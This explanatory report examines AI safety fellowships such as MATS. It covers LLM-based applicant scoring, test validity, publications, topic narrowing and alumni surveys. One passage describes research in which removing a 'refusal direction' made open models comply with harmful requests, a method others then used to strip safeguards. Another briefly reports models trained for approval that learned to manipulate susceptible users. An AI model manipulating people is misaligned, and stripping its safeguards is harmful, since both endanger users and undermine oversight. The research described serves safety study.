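| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people ranked by a stream went on a waiting list. The screen removed fewer than 10% of applicants, and the rubric scores removed 60% of the rest. About 640 of the people in stream review were on the empirical track.

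By the time of the analysis, 108 people had accepted offers. Of these, 40 got their first-choice stream and 66 got one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

### Scoring one applicant

On the empirical track, the language model's scores go into a single number, which MATS calls the composite. It runs from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

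technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research is directly relevant to the work of the streams they want, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

A hypothetical software engineer who has published a little in an adjacent area scores 3 for research skills, 3 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.1, and her composite is 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3, or about 2.81. She would probably reach stream review, where the average among empirical applicants was 2.46. If the model had classified her research as distant, she would have scored 2.44, just below that average.

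MATS chose these weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compared them with weights fitted to the streams' choices. The fitted weights gave mathematics 23% of the total instead of 7%, and machine learning engineering 0% instead of 17.5%. But they predicted the choices only slightly better than MATS's weights, and weighting all five scores equally worked as well as MATS's formula.

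The policy tracks use a different rubric, with a score for analytical communication in place of technical execution.

### Does the composite predict the streams' choices?

AUC measures how well a score predicts stream rankings. It is the chance that a random applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a random applicant whom no stream ranked. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite over all 1,683 empirical applicants. This is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants the streams would see. Among the 791 empirical applicants who applied to particular streams, the AUC is 0.68. (This count is larger than the 640 above because the two tables define stream review differently.)

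MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile of stream review, on the grounds that none of them has a real chance. Its own table contradicts this, since streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second and 30% in the third, compared with 38% in the highest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 applicants in the table whom a stream ranked.

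Some of those low scorers probably reached the streams by another route. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked five of the 14 people MATS let through for doing very well on a coding test. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who got through in the normal way. Eight of the 14 trainees who failed the composite but came through one mentor's separate selection process were also ranked. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that the composite misses some people mentors want.

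Part of the reason is that mentors want different things, so one formula for all of them has to be a compromise. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills.

The language model also advised on whether each applicant suited each stream. It recommended 98% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank, but MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* shows that it recommended 91% of all pairings. The same number of random recommendations would have included about 91% of the ranked applicants. The model's rejections were more useful, since streams ranked fewer than 1% of the applicants it had advised against.

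### The coding test and range restriction

Matching the streams' choices is worthwhile only if the streams choose people who do good research. The best evidence on this concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that MATS used in the same form for three rounds. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared applicants' test scores with their admission and, for those who became fellows, with their mentors' ratings of them. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

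| Round | AUC for admission | Applicants | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with higher test scores were more likely to be admitted, but they did not get better ratings once admitted. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

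That may be right, but the result is weaker than it looks. Mentors rate only fellows, and most fellows did well on the test, so their scores differ less than applicants' scores do. A correlation shrinks when researchers can measure only people whom somebody has already selected on the predictor. This is called range restriction. The usual correction is

*R* = *ru* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among fellows, *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of fellows' scores. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and fellows' scores 50, so *u* is 2. A correlation of 0.15 among fellows then becomes 0.30 ÷ √1.0675, or about 0.29 among applicants.

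This correction alone can't make the coding test look useful, because it moves a correlation further from zero without changing its sign. It would turn −0.18 into about −0.34. Chance doesn't explain the result very well either. The three correlations average about −0.09, and the true figure is probably between −0.23 and +0.05. Even +0.05 would become only about 0.1 after correction in the example.

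But the formula is valid only if MATS selected people on the test alone, and it did not. Someone with a weak coding score could get in with a strong research record. For example, a program might score coding and research out of 5 each and require a total of 8. Most people who get in would be close to that total, so those with 3 for coding would have 5 for research, and those with 5 for coding would often have 3 for research. If good work depends equally on both, mentors would give the two groups similar ratings. The test would then seem to predict nothing, although coding skill contributed to every fellow's work.

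The null result therefore suggests that MATS gains little by using the scores to choose among already strong candidates, but it doesn't prove the test useless. To learn whether low scorers would struggle, MATS would have to admit some without requiring them to be stronger in other ways, and few programs would give up places for that.

### How much an application can reveal

The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, a count of each applicant's skills by level and, from the eighth round on, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh round, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for the eighth and ninth rounds.

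Even these figures are probably too high. MATS seems to have used five features in the seventh round and nine in the others, with 55 to 67 fellows per round. In a group that small, nine features with no predictive value would explain about 15% of the variation by chance. After the standard adjustment, the features explain nothing in the seventh round, about 24% in the eighth and about 12% in the ninth.

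Most of a fellow's rating therefore depends on things that the application doesn't reveal, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor get on. The ratings are imprecise too. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together, so a mentor who likes a fellow may be marking everything up. Reviewers who graded fellows' research plans often disagreed with the mentors. The correlation between the two was 0.23 in the seventh round, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth, according to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*

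Human reviewers may still judge applications better than the language model does. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from the earlier central review explained 16% and 18% of the variation in fellows' ratings in two rounds, while the language model's counts of applicants' skills explained 5% and 6%. MATS considers the comparison unfair because the full rubric does much more than count skills. MATS could not yet test the full composite score because the summer 2026 fellows had only just started and had no ratings.

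BlueDot's ratings of its course applicants had a similar weakness, since top-rated people were hardly more likely than others to submit a good project. Medical schools are also considering automated scoring. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Competency Based Application Review* describes adjusting an AI system until it agrees with experts on examples they have scored. The system then scores new applications for qualities such as empathy and highlights the passages behind each score, so that committee members can check the scores. This would make reviewing faster and more consistent. But a system adjusted to agree with reviewers will also reproduce their mistakes, and MATS has the same problem when it judges its composite by the streams' choices.

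### Work tests, interviews and trial projects

In summer 2026, 393 empirical applicants took a MATS work test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. Their results had almost no correlation (0.03) with their composite scores, so the test seems to measure something the composites don't. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants whom MATS graded as exceeding expectations and 12% of those it graded below expectations, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* If mentors saw the grades, they may have been influenced by them when ranking applicants.

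The large stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together at MATS sets a five-hour engineering task. Among the 87 people who completed it, the composite had a correlation of only 0.05 with the task score, as MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports. These people had already passed several stages, so range restriction applies here as well. The writing test on the policy tracks did little better than chance at predicting who got a ranking, with an AUC of 0.53 among 82 people in MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

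Other programs rely more on interviews. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag recorded the application steps and hours for seven programs in one season, including MARS, a mostly online, part-time mentorship program. The applicant had spent a summer doing red-teaming research at an insurance company and had published a paper in another field.

| Program | Steps after the first form | Hours in total | Result |
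|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Stream applications, coding test, research proposal | 22 | Rejected |
| Astra | Coding test, essays for two organisations, five-hour research task, 30-minute interview | 17.5 | Offer accepted |
| SPAR | Project questions, two interviews | 9 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | Machine learning test | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | Recorded interview, one-hour live interview | 3.5 | Offer |
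| CHAI internship | Coding test | 3 | Not yet decided |
| MARS | Project questions | 3 | Rejected |

Astra's research task was the most like actual research. Applicants received a topic and had five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a presentation. ERA's recorded interview gave applicants 30 seconds to think and five minutes to answer, and an interviewer from the field then asked them abstract questions about AI safety. ERA's process took one applicant, yeedrag, far less time than Astra's and was their favourite, though it probably favours people who talk well over people who are good at running experiments.

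MATS rejected the applicant yeedrag despite a perfect score on the coding test, but Astra accepted them with the same score and references. The two programs may have looked for different things, or chance may have played a part. None of the seven programs seems to have published a comparison of fellows' interview or work test results with their later performance.

A mentor probably learns more from a trial project than from any of these methods. MATS chose its first fellows after a paid, part-time trial of 60 hours. Giving the 804 people in stream review the same trial would take about 48,000 hours of work, as much as 100 fellows do in a 12-week program.

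### The cost to applicants

yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to the seven programs. Of the 22 hours spent on MATS, 13 went on applications to particular streams. In summer 2026, MATS asked for these only after it had scored applicants, so more than half of them never had to write any. If all 2,203 applicants spent four hours on the first form, as yeedrag did on an earlier version, they spent about 8,800 hours in total, or 70 for every offer.

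Applying to more streams seems to help up to a point. In MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, streams ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two, about 18% of those who applied to three to ten, and 27% of those who applied to 11 to 15. There was no clear gain beyond 15. MATS attributes most of the difference to strong applicants applying more widely, but in its model the number of streams mattered more than the composite. Applicants who only have time for two streams should probably try to apply to a third.

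### AI-written applications

Language models make applications quicker to write and harder to judge. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of applicants. One question asked which AI risks matter most, and MATS also uses it to check motives. Streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose answer to that question was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer Pangram classified as human-written.

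Reviewers may have marked AI-written answers down, or the answers may have been worse. Pangram also makes mistakes, which MATS thinks are more likely for non-native English speakers who use AI to edit their own writing. MATS recommended a more explicit policy, which seems fair given that a language model does the first round of marking.

A more serious problem is that applicants can score well on the test of research taste by misusing AI. MATS caught 24 people doing this, and their average score was 64, the same as the best honest group's. Streams ranked three of them. Applicants whom MATS didn't catch would have looked like some of its strongest candidates. The coding test has the same weakness, because MATS banned AI but didn't supervise the test when yeedrag took it.

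### References and fairness

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Having such a referee can be a sign that an applicant has already done good work in the field, but it can also reflect living near people who work in it or being able to afford an unpaid project.

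Fellows' later ratings give little reason to weight references from safety organisations heavily. In the ninth round, fellows with such a reference averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the type of referee did not help predict ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account. MATS still suggested pointing out these references to streams, which would probably help people with contacts more than it would improve the choice of fellows.

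Men and women have had similar chances of getting into MATS. Women were accepted at slightly higher rates than men in the seventh round (11% against 8%) and the ninth (10% against 9%), and at slightly lower rates in the eighth (5% against 7%) and the tenth (7% against 8%). These differences are small enough to be chance. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* found no clear change when MATS centralised its reviews. Women made up 24% of applicants who gave their gender in the seventh round and 31% in the tenth. For most racial groups, the numbers were too small to draw conclusions. These figures cover only people who completed an application, so they leave out anyone put off by the hours, the coding test or the lack of a referee.

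### Rejection and reapplying

Programs differ in how they reject applicants. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are overqualified or who applied to the wrong program, while some others send a few generic sentences. Detailed feedback takes staff time, and it matters most to applicants who get as far as a long work test.

Programs sometimes send applicants the wrong decision. SPAR told one applicant, yeedrag, that no project had accepted them. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised to hear this and got in touch, and yeedrag got a place after contacting the organisers. CHAI accidentally invited all its applicants to the next stage, then rejected many of them an hour later.

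The usual advice to apply again has some support. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants in stream review, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. Some returning applicants had probably gained skills or learned to write a better application. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so someone MATS rejected at the first screen probably has less than a 15% chance of being ranked.

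## What fellows produce and whether programs narrow the field

Papers are the easiest part of fellows' research to count. By early 2026, MATS fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations in total. MATS reported an organisational h-index of 37, meaning that at least 37 papers had 37 or more citations each.

An h-index doesn't show how citations are spread across papers. If MATS had exactly 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, its top 37 papers could have anywhere from 43% of the citations to all of them. The minimum is 3,219 citations, because the other 113 papers could have at most 37 each, or 4,181 together. A single paper could have as many as 6,068, if the other 36 in the top 37 had 37 each and the rest had none.

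A few projects may account for most of a program's value. A commenter on MATS's summer 2023 report guessed that one to three papers and one to five people would provide most of that round's impact, and MATS found the guess about people plausible.

The index also tends to be higher for larger and older programs, since it isn't adjusted for the number of fellows. It almost never falls, because papers keep their citations, and a program that adds 120 fellows in a round will probably raise it even if the average paper gets worse. MATS's totals amount to about one paper for every three fellows, but that ratio isn't a fellow's chance of publishing, because fellows share papers, some write several, and the newest haven't had time to finish. Well-known mentors are often co-authors, and their names may attract citations regardless of what the fellow contributed.

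MATS's report on its spring 2024 extension gives more detail on individual fellows. About 75% of them published their research as a conference paper, preprint, blog post or codebase. The report is inconsistent about how much of this passed peer review. According to its summary, conferences accepted work from 57% of the fellows who published, which would be about 15 of the 36. According to the main text, 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 20.

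Both figures seem to depend on surveys that only 16 and 18 fellows answered, and those with a paper to report may have been more likely to reply. MATS had also picked these fellows for the extension, so the rate for everyone in the round was probably lower. About equal numbers of fellows fell short of, met and exceeded their own goals for output. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for its earlier cohorts is also loose, because it includes public technical outputs as well as papers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*.

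### What mentors thought of the work

In summer 2023, MATS also asked mentors to rate how strongly they wanted each fellow's project to continue, from 1 (fine if it stopped) to 10 (very disappointed if it stopped). Mentors gave 18% of projects a 10 and 28% a 9.

MATS's summary originally led with the more flattering figure that 94% of projects scored 7 or higher. Readers objected that people tend to inflate scores. A common measure of customer satisfaction counts 7 and 8 as neutral and only 9 and 10 as positive, and by that standard fewer than half the projects excited their mentors. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving anything higher unless it was obviously justified.

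Another weakness of the ratings is that mentors were often rating work they had helped design. They were also judging whether the work should continue, and a promising question can deserve more time even if the first results are poor.

In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or about 43 people, could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. The spring extension, which drew on the same round, had 36 fellows. About nine months after the main program ended, no more than about 20 of them had a peer-reviewed paper, and some of those papers may not have been first-author or at a top conference. This suggests that the mentors were optimistic, though the comparison is a little unfair to them because MATS had asked what fellows could do, not what they would do, and some fellows outside the extension may have published.

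### Papers that others built on

Citations and ratings don't show what a fellow actually did, which is easier to see by following one line of work.

Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, the program's first mentor. She worked on steering, which changes how a model behaves by altering its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Alex Turner, another MATS mentor, and his colleagues had already steered a model using the difference between two prompts. Panickssery and her co-authors used many pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and the other not. They ran the pairs through Meta's language model Llama 2 and averaged the differences in its internal activity to get a list of numbers representing the behaviour. Adding this list to the model's activity made the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it made the behaviour less likely.

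Their paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Panickssery went on to work at Anthropic and has mentored fellows at MATS and SPAR.

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, who were MATS fellows the following winter, made a similar comparison to study why chat models refuse harmful requests. They subtracted a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. In 13 openly available models, this difference largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Panickssery was a co-author. Other people soon used the method to strip safeguards from open models, although cheap retraining could already do the same thing.

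Arditi later joined Anthropic's fellowship. There he worked with Runjin Chen and others on "persona vectors", which apply the same kind of subtraction to traits such as malice and flattery. Developers can use them to watch for changes in a model's character during training and find training data that might cause them.

Other fellows' papers have revealed problems rather than provided tools. In one project from summer 2024, fellows trained language models to win simulated users' approval. The models learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible, while behaving normally with everyone else. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the work, according to *Satvik Golechha*, MATS's profile of the former fellow.

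### A method that disappointed

Projects that start with a fashionable method and then look for a use for it seem more likely to fail. In 2023, many interpretability researchers were excited about sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity into "features", each meant to represent a recognisable idea. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind included lectures on them in his training for prospective winter 2023–24 fellows.

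Researchers then tried to use the features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, but generally did no better than with simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Teams that analysed the same model got different features, and some features were vaguer than their labels. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. In 2025, Nanda's team reported that linear probes, the simple classifiers that ARENA teaches, were better at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

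Such a project can still produce a paper, because a careful negative result is useful to others. But a fellow with 12 weeks has little time to start again after finding that a simpler method works just as well. Nanda's stream now covers a range of methods, including reading a model's written reasoning and changing parts of it, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* tells applicants that the choice of method depends on the problem.

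### Publishing on a short schedule

Conference deadlines put pressure on fellows to choose work they can finish quickly. Fellows who started in January 2024 had until 22 May, about 19 weeks, to submit a paper to NeurIPS, and a workshop on interpretability had a deadline a week later. MATS found that such deadlines shaped fellows' approach and focus during the extension that followed the ten-week main program. Fellows had reason to care about the deadlines, since more than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety when the main program ended.

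Steering research suits this schedule because a fellow can test an idea on an open model in an afternoon, and a reviewer can see whether the behaviour changed. It is much harder to write a paper by May on whether a system far more capable than its overseers would keep the goals they trained into it. Fellows usually study a smaller question about an existing model, and the answer may not hold for the more capable system they worry about.

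Publishing makes beginners finish something and lets people outside the program check it. A commenter on the summer 2023 report argued that good original work is a strong sign of a fellow's potential, and that a whole round without any would be a reason to rethink the program. Someone who has never done research probably also learns more from a question they can answer quickly than from one they might not answer for years.

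Programs can reduce the pressure while still producing papers. MATS reports that fellows in the large stream shared by Anthropic and Redwood researchers usually finish their papers after the main program, with further funding and mentoring. It also reports that fellows at the Alignment Research Center mostly work on several projects and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about others' research. However, fellows choose their projects in the first weeks, before they know whether they will get an extension, so cautious fellows still have a reason to pick something small.

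### How programs might narrow the field

Critics worry that training hundreds of people this way could narrow the field, though a few good papers on steering do it no harm. Mentors propose most of the topics, so fellows learn the kind of research their mentors already do. Some fellows then become mentors and offer similar projects. Topics that give quick results also lead to more papers in a short program, and those papers help fellows get the jobs from which programs later recruit mentors.

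Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Some fellows later become mentors, including Panickssery and Arthur Conmy, who now leads a stream that includes interpretability. The MATS page *Arthur Conmy* tells applicants that fast execution and good judgment about the next step are highly important. OpenAI's safety fellowship has a similar preference, for empirically grounded work, according to Help Net Security.

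Employers may add to the effect. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top three choices when 23 MATS fellows said which organisations they most wanted to meet at a careers fair in winter 2023–24. One commenter suspected that fellows wanted to work at these companies because of their research, but also chose that research because they wanted to work there. Nanda replied that some safety research needs direct access to the most capable models, which only the companies have.

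MATS recognised the risk early. In its report on that round, it compared its roughly 60 fellows with the field's total of about 500 technical safety researchers. It said that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally change the make-up of the field.

### Counting the topics

The mechanism is plausible, but showing that it has narrowed the field requires counting what people work on. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each by research theme. Garg, who had been applying to AI safety positions mostly without success, saw each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth training people to do.

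This count is a sensible way to find out what programs offer, but it will understate policy's share of the field because the four lists leave out GovAI, IAPS and ERA, which do a great deal of policy work. The lists also mix different units. A SPAR project might have a few unpaid, part-time mentees, while a MATS stream might have ten full-time fellows.

Many projects belong to more than one theme. For example, one project on SPAR's spring 2026 list looks inside a model for signs of deception and tries to stop harmful actions before they happen. It is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The themes' shares of projects can therefore add up to more than 100%, and two people labelling the same list might get different results.

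A single count also can't show whether the field is narrowing, because that requires a comparison over time. MATS has published shares for some of its rounds. The table gives the shares for its final projects in summer 2023, its research the following winter, and its plan for summer 2024.

| Round | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20%, mechanistic interpretability only | About 33% | Not given |
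| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |

Interpretability's share appears to have doubled within months, though the first figure uses a narrower definition. Nanda had ten of the 63 fellows that winter. MATS then decided that interpretability had become too dominant and planned to reduce it. A few mentors can therefore change the mix of topics quickly, but so can the staff who decide how many fellows each mentor gets. The program doesn't seem stuck on one topic, although three rounds are too few to show a slow trend.

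The balance between experiments and other kinds of research may be harder to change. About four in five applicants who reached MATS's stream review in summer 2026 were on the empirical track.

### What the right mix would be

The critics and MATS disagree about what the shares should be. After summer 2023, one commenter thought evaluations and interpretability should perhaps have had half the share they did, or less, to leave more room for speculative and neglected ideas, but admitted it was hard to be confident. MATS replied that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value, and that it supported more speculative work mainly in case it led to a new approach.

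The disagreement depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. If they will, quick experiments are a good use of a newcomer's time. Otherwise, the programs are preparing many people for the wrong problem, and publishing many papers would not reveal the mistake.

MATS also says it chooses mentors partly to keep its research varied. In summer 2023, it supported work on agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and an early form of steering. It now has seven tracks, including theory and biosecurity. But a list of tracks doesn't show how many fellows are on each, and adding a track with two or three places wouldn't change the overall mix much.

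MATS said it had tried to expand in governance but could not find enough mentors. It approached seven people for summer 2023, and only one was interested. Before summer 2024, it approached 25, and seven were interested. It ended up with at least four governance mentors out of 40.

A commenter who worked in AI policy was not fully satisfied, arguing that fellows' interests partly reflect the mentors and applicants MATS selects. He pointed out that ERA planned to give two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. MATS replied that ERA, GovAI, IAPS and others were already making good use of the available governance mentors.

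This is a fairly good answer to the charge that MATS narrows the field, because one program can specialise without doing so as long as other programs specialise in something else. The answer is weaker for research areas with few dedicated programs.

### PIBBSS and Iliad

Two smaller fellowships were set up to bring in people and ideas that the others might miss. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines, like biology, philosophy and the social sciences, and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. These disciplines have long studied how animals, brains and institutions pursue goals, so fellows can bring questions and methods that a mentor in machine learning would not have thought of.

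One of the 2024 fellows moved into developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. The organisers thought he might not have found this work without the fellowship. He planned to keep working with researchers in the area and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

But PIBBSS has also moved closer to the rest of the field. According to *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, the 2024 fellows were more senior than the 2023 group, produced more work that was ready to publish, worked more with current machine learning systems, and were better integrated with the wider AI safety community. These changes probably helped fellows find colleagues and jobs, but they could also make PIBBSS less distinctive, since its purpose is to bring in ideas that the field lacks.

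Iliad focuses on the mathematics of alignment, so its natural candidates are mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who may have little interest in running experiments on language models. The MATS stream on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, looks for similar people.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts Iliad and PIBBSS in its most advanced stage, alongside MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. Its author used Claude to help fill in the list and calls the placements "somewhat vibes based". If the placements are right, neither Iliad nor PIBBSS is an easy first step for someone new to research.

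Theory programs also look worse on the usual measures of output. A proof can take years to finish and longer to attract citations, and few people can judge whether an unfinished one is going well. A funder who compared Iliad with MATS by papers per fellow would probably favour MATS, even if both were doing equally valuable work. That choice would narrow the field further, whatever the programs intended.

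## Where alumni go and how much the program caused

Most programs exist to bring people into the field, so they report where their alumni work as well as what those alumni publish. They usually learn where alumni work by asking them, and those who have left the field have less reason to reply.

### Surveys of MATS alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work. That is 56 people out of roughly 157. The survey can't show what the other 85 were doing, but the share for all alumni must lie between two limits:

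lowest share = *r* × *p*

highest share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the response rate (46%) and *p* is the share of respondents doing alignment work (78%). If no nonrespondents did such work, the overall share would be 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If all of them did, it would be 54 percentage points higher, or about 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents did alignment work half as often as respondents, the overall share would be about 57%.

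When Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, only 24 of 249 past participants answered its survey. Four of them (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, but the share among all participants could be as low as 1.6%. Arb therefore also looked up 101 participants from three of the online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before. Eight were left after it excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. This method doesn't depend on survey replies, but Arb still had to guess what those eight would have done without the camp.

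MATS now gives a slightly higher figure than in 2024. When it advertised its summer 2026 round, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. In a call for applications in autumn 2025, and again for its autumn 2026 round, it more carefully limited both figures to people who had graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent fellows is reasonable, because many are still on extensions. But MATS doesn't explain in any of these notices how it counted or how many people it could not trace. "Safety or security" is also a broader category than alignment work, so the two surveys' figures don't show that more alumni now stay in the field.

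MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. About 450 people had been through the program by then, so the response rate was probably around 27%. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It analysed the 106 respondents from its fourth round onwards and reported which benefits they credited to the program.

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
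| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table of benefits that alumni named, but MATS claims in its written summary that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni name skills less often. MATS is right only if the résumé, connections and reference count as one benefit, with a combined 75 mentions. The difference matters because better skills make someone a better researcher, while a better reference may only change which applicant gets a job.

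The survey's frontier lab column is not a reliable measure of how many alumni work at frontier labs or how many have capabilities jobs. MATS's percentages work out to 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people are in both groups. Some overlap makes sense, since a member of Anthropic's safety team could belong in both. But for one recent round the frontier lab figure is 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the many alumni at nonprofits and government institutes.

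### What other programs report

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters checked the public claims of 17 programs. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs. Only two programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had decided before a cohort started how it would measure success, and none had compared its participants with applicants it rejected.

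Some of the highest placement figures come from the programs' own advertising. LASR Labs claims in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, without giving the counts behind that figure. Talos reported 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

ERA gives no placement rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* page has 12 testimonials and lists employers for 27 of more than 200 fellows, so readers can't tell whether the others had similar careers or left the field. One former fellow thinks it highly likely that they would not be in their current job without the fellowship. Such lists also go out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis under GovAI, although her profile on the same page says she now works at Microsoft.

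After the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment in which it reported the response rate and tried to account for people who hadn't replied. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good hoped to have one for its next cohort. Ryan Kidd of MATS says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

Several programs can claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says Apollo would not exist without MATS, which lists it among its alumni's startups. AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders among its participants. Both programs may have helped, but adding up their totals would count Apollo twice.

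### Why people do more than one fellowship

One researcher reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, including 13 who did both. The table shows the six fellowships with the most profiles.

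| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The researcher estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni, because not everyone mentions a fellowship on LinkedIn. People are probably less likely to list short or little-known ones, so the true share who did more than one program may be higher. The dataset also includes current fellows, who haven't had time to do another. About 80% of the alumni still seemed to be working in AI safety, but the researcher made that count quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work.

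Some people may do a second fellowship because three months is too short to move into a new field and they need six. The order in which people do fellowships supports this explanation. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true for MATS fellows. Thirteen people went directly between ERA and GovAI, and another 13 between SPAR and MATS. This looks like people moving from easier programs to more selective ones. But about 10% of each MATS cohort has attended MATS before, which is harder to explain as a move to a more selective program.

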